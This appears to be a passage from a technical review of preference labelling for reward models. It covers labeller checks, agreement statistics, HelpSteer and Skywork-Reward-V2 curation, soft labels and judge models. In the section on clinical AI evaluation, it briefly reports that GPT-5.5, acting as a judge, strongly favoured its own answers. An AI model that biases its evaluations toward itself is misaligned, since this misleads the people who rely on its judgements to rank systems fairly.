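HelpSteer3 provides better evidence that labels can differ between vendors. Scale AI's labellers most often said that one response was clearly "better", while the combined labels from Translated's labellers clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train people to give stronger judgements. But Translated's labellers worked on different prompts, which may have been easy enough that most models answered them about equally well. Giving both vendors a few hundred of the same pairs would separate the two explanations. Without this test, a reward model trained on strengths of preference could learn a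 difference between vendors as if it were a difference between languages.

### Indicators for each labeller

No single indicator identifies every problem. The table uses the rates from the earlier tables to show what to expect from labellers with different habits. The assumptions are that the order of responses is random, that the developer swaps the two responses when a pair is repeated, and that the expert chooses the longer response in 55% of pairs.

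| Habit | Agreement with expert | Golden questions passed | Self-agreement | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every item | 75% | 98% | 95% | |
| Guesses on 40% of items | 65% | 79% | 77% | Short times on some items |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 50% | 0% | First response always wins |
| Always picks the longer response | 55% | Depends on the questions | 100% | Longer response always wins |
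| Copies a chatbot | High | High | High | Similar wording in reasons |

Pass rates on a few dozen questions are imprecise. If a labeller passes 28 of 30 golden questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 98%. Under the labeller model, this means the labeller could be careful on anywhere from about 60% of items to all of them. A developer can use such results to decide whom to test further, but they are a poor basis for dismissing someone.

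Labellers need at least enough time to read each item. An average HelpSteer3 item has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words in all. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes about four minutes, before any rating or writing. A median of one minute would be suspicious, but a long time is little evidence of careful work because the labeller may have left the page open. Items vary in length, so it is fairer to compare labellers on the same items or on time per thousand characters.

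A developer can measure position bias by counting how often each labeller prefers the first response. With 100 labels per person, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so an unbiased labeller will usually choose the first response between 40% and 60% of the time. A cut-off of two standard errors would still flag about 290 unbiased people in a pool of 6,400. Testing the flagged labellers again on new items would clear most of those unbiased people.

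The average label across a dataset can reveal a smaller shared bias. HelpSteer3's labels run from −3, favouring the first response, to +3, favouring the second. The overall average is −0.003, and Wang and colleagues conclude that position bias is low. But the average for coding pairs is −0.128, about six standard errors from zero. If a typical label has a strength of 2, the first response won about 53% of the coding pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that this could be because labellers favoured the first response or because better models appeared first more often. Showing new labellers some of the coding pairs with the responses swapped would distinguish the two causes.

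## Handling disagreement and combining labels

When several people label the same pair of responses, a developer can take a majority vote, average their strengths of preference, record the share of labellers who preferred each response, or drop the pair from the training data. The best choice depends largely on why the labellers disagree.

### Weighted kappa

Kappa, used above to compare judge models with people, corrects agreement for chance, but its basic form treats a small difference like a complete contradiction. Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily. Let O be the average squared difference between two labellers' labels for the same pair, and E the average squared difference if their labels were matched at random. Then

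weighted kappa = 1 − O / E

As before, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. In the example below, two labellers score 100 pairs as −1 if the first response is better, 0 for a tie and +1 if the second is better.

| | Second labeller: −1 | Second labeller: 0 | Second labeller: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: −1 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| First labeller: 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| First labeller: +1 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

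The labellers agree on 70 pairs, differ by one step on 20 and by two steps on 10, so O = (20 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.6. Random matching would produce one-step differences 32% of the time and two-step differences another 32%, so E = 0.32 + 4 × 0.32 = 1.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/1.6, or about 0.63. If all 30 disagreements were one step apart, weighted kappa would be about 0.80, although the labellers would still agree on 70 pairs.

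Kappa also depends on how varied the labels are. If nearly every response gets the same rating, E, the disagreement expected by chance, is small, and even minor differences lower kappa.

### How HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 merge labels

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three labellers rate the helpfulness of each response in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, and added two more if the ratings differed by more than two points. Samples had 3.41 labellers on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which these still differed by more than two points. They chose two points as a compromise, because people can differ in taste without misunderstanding the task.

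*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar rule to direct comparisons of the response pairs, and HelpSteer3 later used it too. Three to five people label each pair from −3 to +3, with no option for 0. The developers keep the three labels that agree most and drop the pair if these differ by more than two. Otherwise, they average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

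Suppose five people give the labels −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. The three labels closest to each other are +1, +2 and +2, which average 1.67, which rounds to a merged label of +2. Two of the five people preferred the other response, but the merged label doesn't show this. Averaging all five labels would give 0.4, which rounds to 0, and neither project trains reward models on pairs with a merged label of 0.

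Because labellers can't choose 0, three labels that differ by at most two can favour different responses only if each is −1 or +1. The average of such a mix always rounds to 0, and pairs with a merged label of 0 don't reach reward model training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs had a merged label of 0. If a pair used in training has three retained labels, they therefore all favour the same response, even if the original group was divided.

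### Reading published agreement figures

The table shows how much weighted kappa depends on which labels it covers.

| Dataset | Labels covered | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, reviews and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
| | After also dropping samples with large differences | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All raw preferences | 0.489 |
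| | Closest three, large differences dropped | 0.843 |
| | The same, without pairs merged to 0 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3 | Closest three, large differences dropped | 0.890 |
| HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences* | All labels, including pairs dropped from the release | 0.389 |
| MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences* | All four labels for each pair | 0.268 |

HelpSteer3's 0.890 covers only labels that the developers selected for agreement, while the two figures from *Diverging Preferences* include the disagreements. Comparing these figures therefore doesn't show that HelpSteer3's labellers agreed three times as much as MultiPref's. HelpSteer2-Preference better shows the effect of selection, because the same rule raised its kappa from 0.489 to 0.843.

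Selecting the closest labels can produce perfect agreement even when the labels are random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between −1 and +1, at least three of them must get the same result, so keeping the closest three labels gives a weighted kappa of 1. The effect is weaker with six possible labels, and pairs that received only three labels are unaffected, but selection still raises kappa.

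The figures for unselected labels aren't fully comparable either. MultiPref's labellers compared two responses directly and could declare a tie. For HelpSteer2, *Diverging Preferences* calculated each preference by subtracting one helpfulness rating from the other. Labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference chose directly between two responses, with no option to declare a tie.

Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3's 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. But the HelpSteer3 figure includes pairs merged to 0 and the 0.878 excludes them, so the closer comparison is with 0.843.

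### Why labellers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. Labellers strongly preferred different responses in 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs.

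The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
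| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than labelling mistakes. The table supports this only in part. "Errors" here means mistakes in the responses, which some labellers may overlook or consider minor. The table has no category for labellers who clicked without reading, and a plausible reason to disagree doesn't prove that the labellers had it in mind. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

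The amount of disagreement alone doesn't show whether labellers made mistakes or have different tastes. If four labellers each made a random mistake on 10% of pairs that had a clear answer, they would disagree on 34% of those pairs. Separating the two causes requires other evidence, such as whether people give the same answer when asked again.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the two datasets and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged ratings, the two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When labellers strongly preferred opposite responses, the average difference was 1.34, closer to that for an agreed winner than for a tie.

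Training on every label instead of the majority vote made Bradley-Terry models less decisive, but it didn't help them recognise divisive pairs. The test measured how often a model rated a random pair whose labels diverged as more divisive than a random pair whose labels agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the model scored 0.46 when trained on majority votes and 0.44 when trained on all labels.

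Judge models can also pick a winner when people disagree. The judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested did so in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed (73%). A judge like this can penalise a policy for a reasonable choice, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

### Labellers who disagree with themselves

A person's label may also change when they see the same item again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They propose four tests:

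| What changes | What an unstable answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Time: the labeller sees the same item later | The labeller may have no real preference |
| Wording: the same request in other words | The labeller forms a preference from surface features |
| Order: the responses swap places | The labeller is not reading carefully |
| Item: a different question about the same value | The labeller has no position or an unsettled one |

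None of the tests detects people who understand "helpful" differently but apply their own meaning consistently. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups answer the same items.

The position paper's evidence comes from scores on 100-point scales, not from preference pairs. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as mistakes in doing the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. The sample can't show how common each type is, because it contains only inconsistent scores. In classifying the cases, the researchers also considered whether anyone could have a real preference about the content, so it isn't surprising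 that they classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

The paper gives two inconsistency rates for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 19.9% of 683 pairs of scores and 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The larger set probably includes scores for different models' responses to the same prompt, and those scores should often differ. The lower rate is therefore a better guide, although it also depends on the 15-point cut-off.

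In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. For three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three such pairs and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

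Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They classed people as inconsistent if their ratings varied relatively widely within themes. They then repeatedly drew five people from each of three groups (all labellers, the more consistent half and the less consistent half) and took a majority vote.

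Counting only the more consistent people changed the whole group's majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and counting only the less consistent people changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons. PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline prompts by design, and majority verdicts change easily on these, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary prompts.

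A more basic problem is that the measure can make careful raters look inconsistent. Prompts on one theme range from mild to severe, so someone who distinguishes between them can have more variable ratings than someone who calls them all harmful. This could help explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency, but they leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

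Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same dataset as information about people's values. They found that personal characteristics such as education and experience of online abuse predicted ratings, but explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% with interactions between them. Much of the remaining variation comes from the prompts, so these figures don't show how much of the disagreement is random.

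### Removing disagreement or keeping it

The main argument for removing disagreement is that a label with little support is more likely to be wrong. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues exclude pairs whose merged label is 0 for this reason. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2's filtered labels also performed well. One based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench, compared with 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had better responses and clearer guidelines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

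Filtering by agreement can also remove more data on some subjects than on others. Many of the disagreements in MultiPref are about safety or the right way to refuse, where developers may most need to know how opinion divides. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when uncertainty is genuine, the spread of labels is the correct training target and a single label distorts it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the problem, notes that combining labels into a single answer relies on assumptions about how labellers make errors.

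A developer can keep the disagreement by training on a soft label, the share q of labellers who prefer response A. The reward model's loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

where the gap is A's score minus B's. The loss is smallest when the gap is ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.41 for a 3–2 vote and 1.39 for a 4–1 vote. A majority vote would treat both as a certain win for A. Training on each label separately has the same effect as using soft labels, except that pairs with more labels count for more.

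In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on soft labels matched the spread of labellers' answers better than models trained on majority votes. The average distance from that spread, measured by KL divergence, was 0.36 for soft labels and 0.57 for majority votes, where 0 is a perfect match. Soft labels are therefore useful if the developer wants to predict how people divide, but this result doesn't show that a policy trained on them would be better. Labels for strength of preference can also help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that they make reward models less confident about subtle or ambiguous pairs.

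With a standard reward model, soft labels and ties have the same limitation. A gap near zero can mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, or that half the labellers strongly prefer each one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, discuss an alternative that gives each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much people's opinions vary. The probability that A wins is

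P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But preference pairs alone can't determine these values. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers gives the same 76%, so the labels can't show whether opinion is narrowly or widely spread.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each response, one showing whether its quality is above a low threshold and the other whether it is above a high one. If a response's quality has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. They report better results than other methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. However, they took the extra labels from reward models or judge models, whose judgments may not vary as people's do.

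*Diverging Preferences* fixed the scale with set cut-offs for a tie, a slight preference and a strong one. The resulting model scored 0.62 at recognising MultiPref's divisive pairs, compared with 0.46 for the standard model, and was just as accurate at predicting preferences. Its score is still too low to decide reliably which individual pairs to remove.

Soft labels don't separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, so a developer still has to check labellers first. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this by repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A developer could exclude people whose answers look random and keep the split in the remaining labels. If the disagreement comes from an ambiguous prompt or instruction, rewriting it is better than filtering or averaging. The split on one pair is also imprecise with few labellers, since a 3–2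 vote is compatible with between 23% and 88% of people preferring the winning response.

### More labels or more pairs

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between several labels on each pair and single labels on more pairs. Suppose labellers are right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

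A majority vote of five labels is correct 83.7% of the time. As explained earlier, errors weaken the preference signal, and a label's value is roughly proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is its accuracy. The table shows this value divided by the total cost of a pair and its labels, where one label costs 1 unit.

| Labels per pair | Accuracy | Value per unit of cost if pairs are free | If a pair costs as much as one label | If a pair costs as much as three labels |
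|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.0% | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Three | 78.4% | 0.108 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 78.4% | 0.133 | 0.094 | 0.060 |
| Five | 83.7% | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.057 |

When new pairs cost little to produce, buying them is better than buying more labels for existing pairs. If pairs are free, three labels on one pair provide only about two-thirds of the value of single labels on three pairs. New pairs also add variety, which isn't included in the table. Once a pair costs about as much as a label, three labels per pair provide as much value for the same money as one label per pair.

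Collecting a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same result as always collecting three, but uses an average of 2.42 labels per pair. This method beats collecting one label per pair once a pair costs more than about 0.4 times as much as a label.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference data project, estimates that each labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. If a label costs $0.50 and a model can write both responses for a few cents, the developer should usually buy one label per pair. If a specialist has to write the prompt for $5, the pair costs as much as ten labels, and buying five labels for it provides about twice as much value per dollar as buying one. The cost of a pair should include the cost of pairs that earlier filters discarded.

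More accurate labellers make voting even less worthwhile when pairs are cheap. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that voting reduces noise considerably when the individual error rate is low, but there is then less noise to remove. At 90% accuracy, a majority vote of three labellers is right 97% of the time, yet the value per label falls from 0.64 with a single labeller to 0.30 with the vote.

Repeated labels are still necessary for a gold set, since errors there would distort every later check. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) recommends majority voting for a small verified set like this because it is too expensive for a whole dataset. If labellers are 70% accurate, it takes about 15 labels per pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A developer also needs several labels on at least a sample of pairs to measure agreement or to see how opinions differ.

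These calculations assume independent mistakes, and voting can make shared mistakes worse. In the earlier example, where a preference for length left labellers only 40% accurate on some pairs, a majority vote of five would be right on 32% of them. The calculations also assume that each pair has a right answer. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), which studies how to assign labels one at a time, defines the right answer as the one most people would give. Under that definition, a pair with a 1–1 vote usually needs another label more than a pair with a 3–0 vote does. But if people are evenly divided, extra labels won't identify a right answer, so a developer needs to set a maximum number of labels per pair and record the split when a pair reaches it.

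## Dividing the labelling between people and models

A developer can pay people to label every pair, have a judge model label every pair, or have people label a small part and use their labels to guide the model. In an example budget, *Skywork-Reward-V2* assumes $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a label from a judge model that sees similar human-labelled pairs. At those prices, labelling a million pairs would cost $500,000 with people or $50,000 with the judge model. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often the judge model agrees with a careful person, and on whether its mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

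### How closely judge models match experts

Experts disagree with one another, so the natural standard for a judge model's agreement with experts is how often experts agree among themselves. Five recent studies allow this comparison. *MKA* (2026) covers objective checks on professional work, such as whether a computed value is correct. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation, spending over an hour on each comparison. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) covers advice on improving a product's design, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers the design of experiments, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) covers research reports.

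| Study | Measure | Judge model with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | Same verdict | 66% | 71% |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, GPT-5.5 | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, two experts | Correlation | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same verdict | 68% | 58% |

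Judge models come close to experts on objective checks but usually fall further behind on matters of professional judgement. The last row is an apparent exception, based on only ten pairs of reports. A judge can agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with each other. For example, if each expert is right 70% of the time, two experts agree on 58% of pairs, while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them on 70%.

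The same reasoning gives a rough value for a judge's label. If every GDPval comparison had one right answer and all errors were independent, the agreement figures would mean that experts are right about 82% of the time and the grading model about 75%. By the formula given earlier, the model's label would be worth 58% of an expert's, which is good value at a small fraction of the price. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pairs, and more labels from the same model don't correct them.

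Mistakes by model judges can change how systems rank. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems to questions doctors had asked at work. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

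With only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones changes tau by 0.33, so these values are imprecise. They also measure agreement on the ranking of systems, not on the labels for single pairs. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed with each other only 74 to 77% of the time.

The newest models still have this problem. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol marked 56 student projects. Their marks correlated with those of teaching assistants at 0.74 and 0.61, but were on average 41 and 48 points lower out of 100. If a model is equally severe towards both responses in a comparison, its severity doesn't affect which one it prefers, but the imperfect correlation would still lead to some wrong choices.

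### The two stages of Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork AI's project is the most detailed public example of people guiding judge models. It started with SynPref-40M, a set of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and over 95% are in English. The pairs already had labels, so Skywork AI mainly checked those labels.

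Language models first describe a pair in five ways: its task category, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging this particular pair. When people checked 500 of these descriptions, they agreed with the category in 96.2% of cases and with the objectivity label in 87.4%.

Stage 1 has eight rounds and covers about a million pairs. Trained labellers verify some of the pairs, which form the gold set, and judge models label a larger "silver" set. The team trains a reward model on the silver pairs and tests it on the gold ones. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people chose in a gold pair. For each gold pair, the team retrieves the k most similar unverified pairs, judged by an embedding of the conversation and the description, where

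k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs. A gold pair that it gets right with p = 0.6 brings in four, and one with p = 0.95 brings in one. Suppose the reward model gets 200 of 1,000 gold pairs wrong and is at least 87.5% certain of the right answer on the others. If no new pair is brought in twice, the gold pairs bring in 1,600 pairs that resemble the model's mistakes and 800 that resemble its successes.

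Judge models then label the retrieved pairs. Their instructions include up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each judge model answers several times, with the two responses in random order, and the team combines the answers first within each model and then across models. The team adds the new labels to the silver set before the next round begins.

Stage 2 processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. It uses the best reward model from stage 1 and a gold reward model trained only on pairs that people verified. One rule keeps a pair if the best reward model gives its chosen response a probability above 0.5, and otherwise sends it to the judge models along with gold examples, as before. A second rule keeps a pair if its label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the judge models. About 5 million pairs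 passed this second check without new labels. In total, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Fewer than 20 human labellers produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the final dataset. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 pairs.

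### What people added

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the Skywork team repeated the first round of stage 1 with different kinds of curation. Each time, they trained a reward model on a small starting dataset plus the newly curated pairs and averaged its test scores. Compared with the starting model, curation by judge models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, and human curation added 2.3. Showing the judge models similar gold pairs as examples added 0.9 points over judge models alone, so the examples recovered part of the benefit of human work at little extra cost.

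A second experiment varied what the labellers could see. The same people labelled three different sets of pairs, one under each condition.

| What labellers could use | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

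Before this experiment, the team trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from the bare pairs is smaller than that, so it may reflect the choice of pairs. The gain from the full protocol is too large to explain this way. However, human curation added 2.3 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, which suggests that results can shift by about a point between experiments.

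More data did not make up for a lack of curation. On an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model above its starting score. With about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Combining all the popular public preference datasets without curation gave a score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

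### Limits of the Skywork results

Both experiments on the separate parts cover only one round, because each later round depends on the one before. Another comparison covers all eight rounds, but it tests human guidance only as a whole.

| Data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Filtered by reward model and judge models, without gold examples | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |

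The gap of 4.8 points may understate the value of human guidance, because the comparison without gold examples still used the main project's best reward model, which had benefited from human labels in earlier rounds. The paper also reports a gap of eight to nine points, but that figure includes discarded pairs that the team put back with their labels reversed.

The two reward models in Stage 2 come from the same project and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement may prove little. The Skywork team tested this by having people judge samples of the pairs the filter kept and the pairs whose labels it reversed.

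| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model based on Llama | 69% | 57% |
| Older model based on Gemma | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Two filters with independent errors should be clearly more accurate together than either is alone. The two older models were not, so they probably shared most of their errors. The best and gold models did somewhat better together, but most of the accuracy came from the gold model alone.

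People still disagreed with 14% of the kept labels. If these are random errors and the rate holds across the dataset, about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels are wrong. By the earlier formula, each label would then be worth about half a clean one on a close comparison. This is acceptable when an extra label costs a cent, but systematic errors would do more damage.

The average score is also an indirect measure, because models or automatic methods produced most of the labels in the tests, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with other models. Two further results make the gains more credible. On a separate set of human labels, the 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, although Skywork collected that set itself and may have used similar guidelines. Policies trained with the reward model also scored higher than policies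 trained with an older Skywork reward model. On four tests of their answers, the averages were 40.9 and 34.4 for a Llama policy, and 52.3 and 49.0 for a Qwen policy.

The data also favour clear-cut preferences, because labellers concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. They also followed guidelines that language models had written for each pair, so part of what the dataset records as human preference came from a model's criteria for a good answer. The paper acknowledges that this protocol may miss minority preferences.

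### Should labellers use language models?

HelpSteer3 forbids its labellers to use language model tools, while Skywork's labellers got their best results with such tools. Skywork's protocol requires a search engine for fact-checking and has labellers ask a language model to run code, but leaves the final decision to the labeller. A model also marks responses to many objective questions as correct or incorrect before a labeller sees them, which saves time.

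The full protocol added search engines and language models together, so the experiment above doesn't show that the ban is a mistake. HelpSteer3 also allows web searches, so only the part of the difference due to language models bears on the ban. Skywork reports a more useful comparison, in which different methods relabelled the gold pairs. The table shows how often each method reproduced the gold labels.

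| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Judge models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Adding models to human work raised agreement by six points on objective pairs and one point on subjective pairs, as one would expect if models help mainly with checking facts, calculations and code. All these figures are biased towards the methods with models, because the people who made the gold labels had also used language models. The 93% figure also comes from judges that saw other gold labels as examples.

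The two policies suit different purposes and workforces. A model that runs the code can prevent a mistake when the label should record which answer is correct, but when it should record which answer a person prefers, the model's opinion can replace that person's. Skywork could also train and supervise its small team, whereas HelpSteer3 had thousands of labellers at two vendors and little chance of checking how each person used a chatbot. A total ban is easier to explain to such a large group than a rule against relying on a chatbot too much.

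Very fast labelling is a warning sign under either policy. Skywork's labellers took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Ten seconds is only enough to read about 40 words, so the fastest labellers probably relied on the model's earlier verdict. A developer can limit this influence by asking labellers for their own choice first, then showing them the model's verdict and recording any change.

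The division between facts and taste also applies to the judge models. Skywork combined all its judge models into one and compared it with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The combined judge scored higher on JudgeBench, which tests correctness (87.8 to 80.0), but the reward model scored higher on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness (86.4 to 82.6). Human labels therefore seem to add most where no calculation or test can determine the answer.

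### Sending each pair to a person or a model

A developer with a fixed budget wants people to label the pairs where a human label would improve the data most. One way to find these pairs is to look for labels that don't fit the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o label every pair and trains a reward model on those labels. It then sorts the pairs by reward gap, which is the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other response. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label, so the label is probably right. People label pairs from the low end of the list, where GPT-4o's choice conflicts with the pattern in its other choices, and the process repeats with a new reward model.

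The experiments used existing human labels from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, but revealed them only for selected pairs. With human labels on 6% of the helpful-and-harmless dataset, accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and with 7% of TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing the same number of pairs at random helped far less. On the helpful-and-harmless dataset, the reported ratio between the two methods implies that random selection gained about one percentage point.

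The choice of pairs alone doesn't account for most of this improvement. Xu and colleagues also repeat each human label four times in the training data and leave out many of the doubtful pairs that only GPT-4o has labelled. They tested the method without these two steps.

| Method after five rounds | Helpful-and-harmless | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels on selected pairs only | 75.8% | 76.0% |
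| The same, with repetition and removal of doubtful pairs | 87.7% | 83.7% |

A much larger number of wrong labels can easily outweigh a few thousand correct ones of the same kind. The random comparison apparently used neither repetition nor removal, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed. A developer who copies only the selection rule should expect little benefit.

This method also finds a model's consistent mistakes less easily than its inconsistent ones. If GPT-4o always favours longer responses, the reward model learns the same preference and gives those pairs large positive gaps. Their labels then look like the safest in the dataset, so people never review them.

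A judge model's stated confidence may be useless, although asking for it would be simpler. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how weighted dice would fall. The model gave its confidence as 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but as 15 when a description almost completely settled how the die would fall and its predictions were nearly perfect.

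Lail separates uncertainty that arises because people are divided about a pair from uncertainty that arises because the judge has too little information about what people think. Another label helps only with the second kind. If the judge predicts an even split and 50 people have already split evenly, a 51st label is almost useless, but a rule that prioritises uncertain predictions would still rank that pair first.

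Lail tested this on about 3,100 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Each rule chose a tenth of the items for more labels. Ranking by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, and ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, and the test couldn't show whether this rule or Lail's was better. The test also didn't use preference pairs. For most developers, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels is therefore a sensible start, but only once some pairs have human labels.

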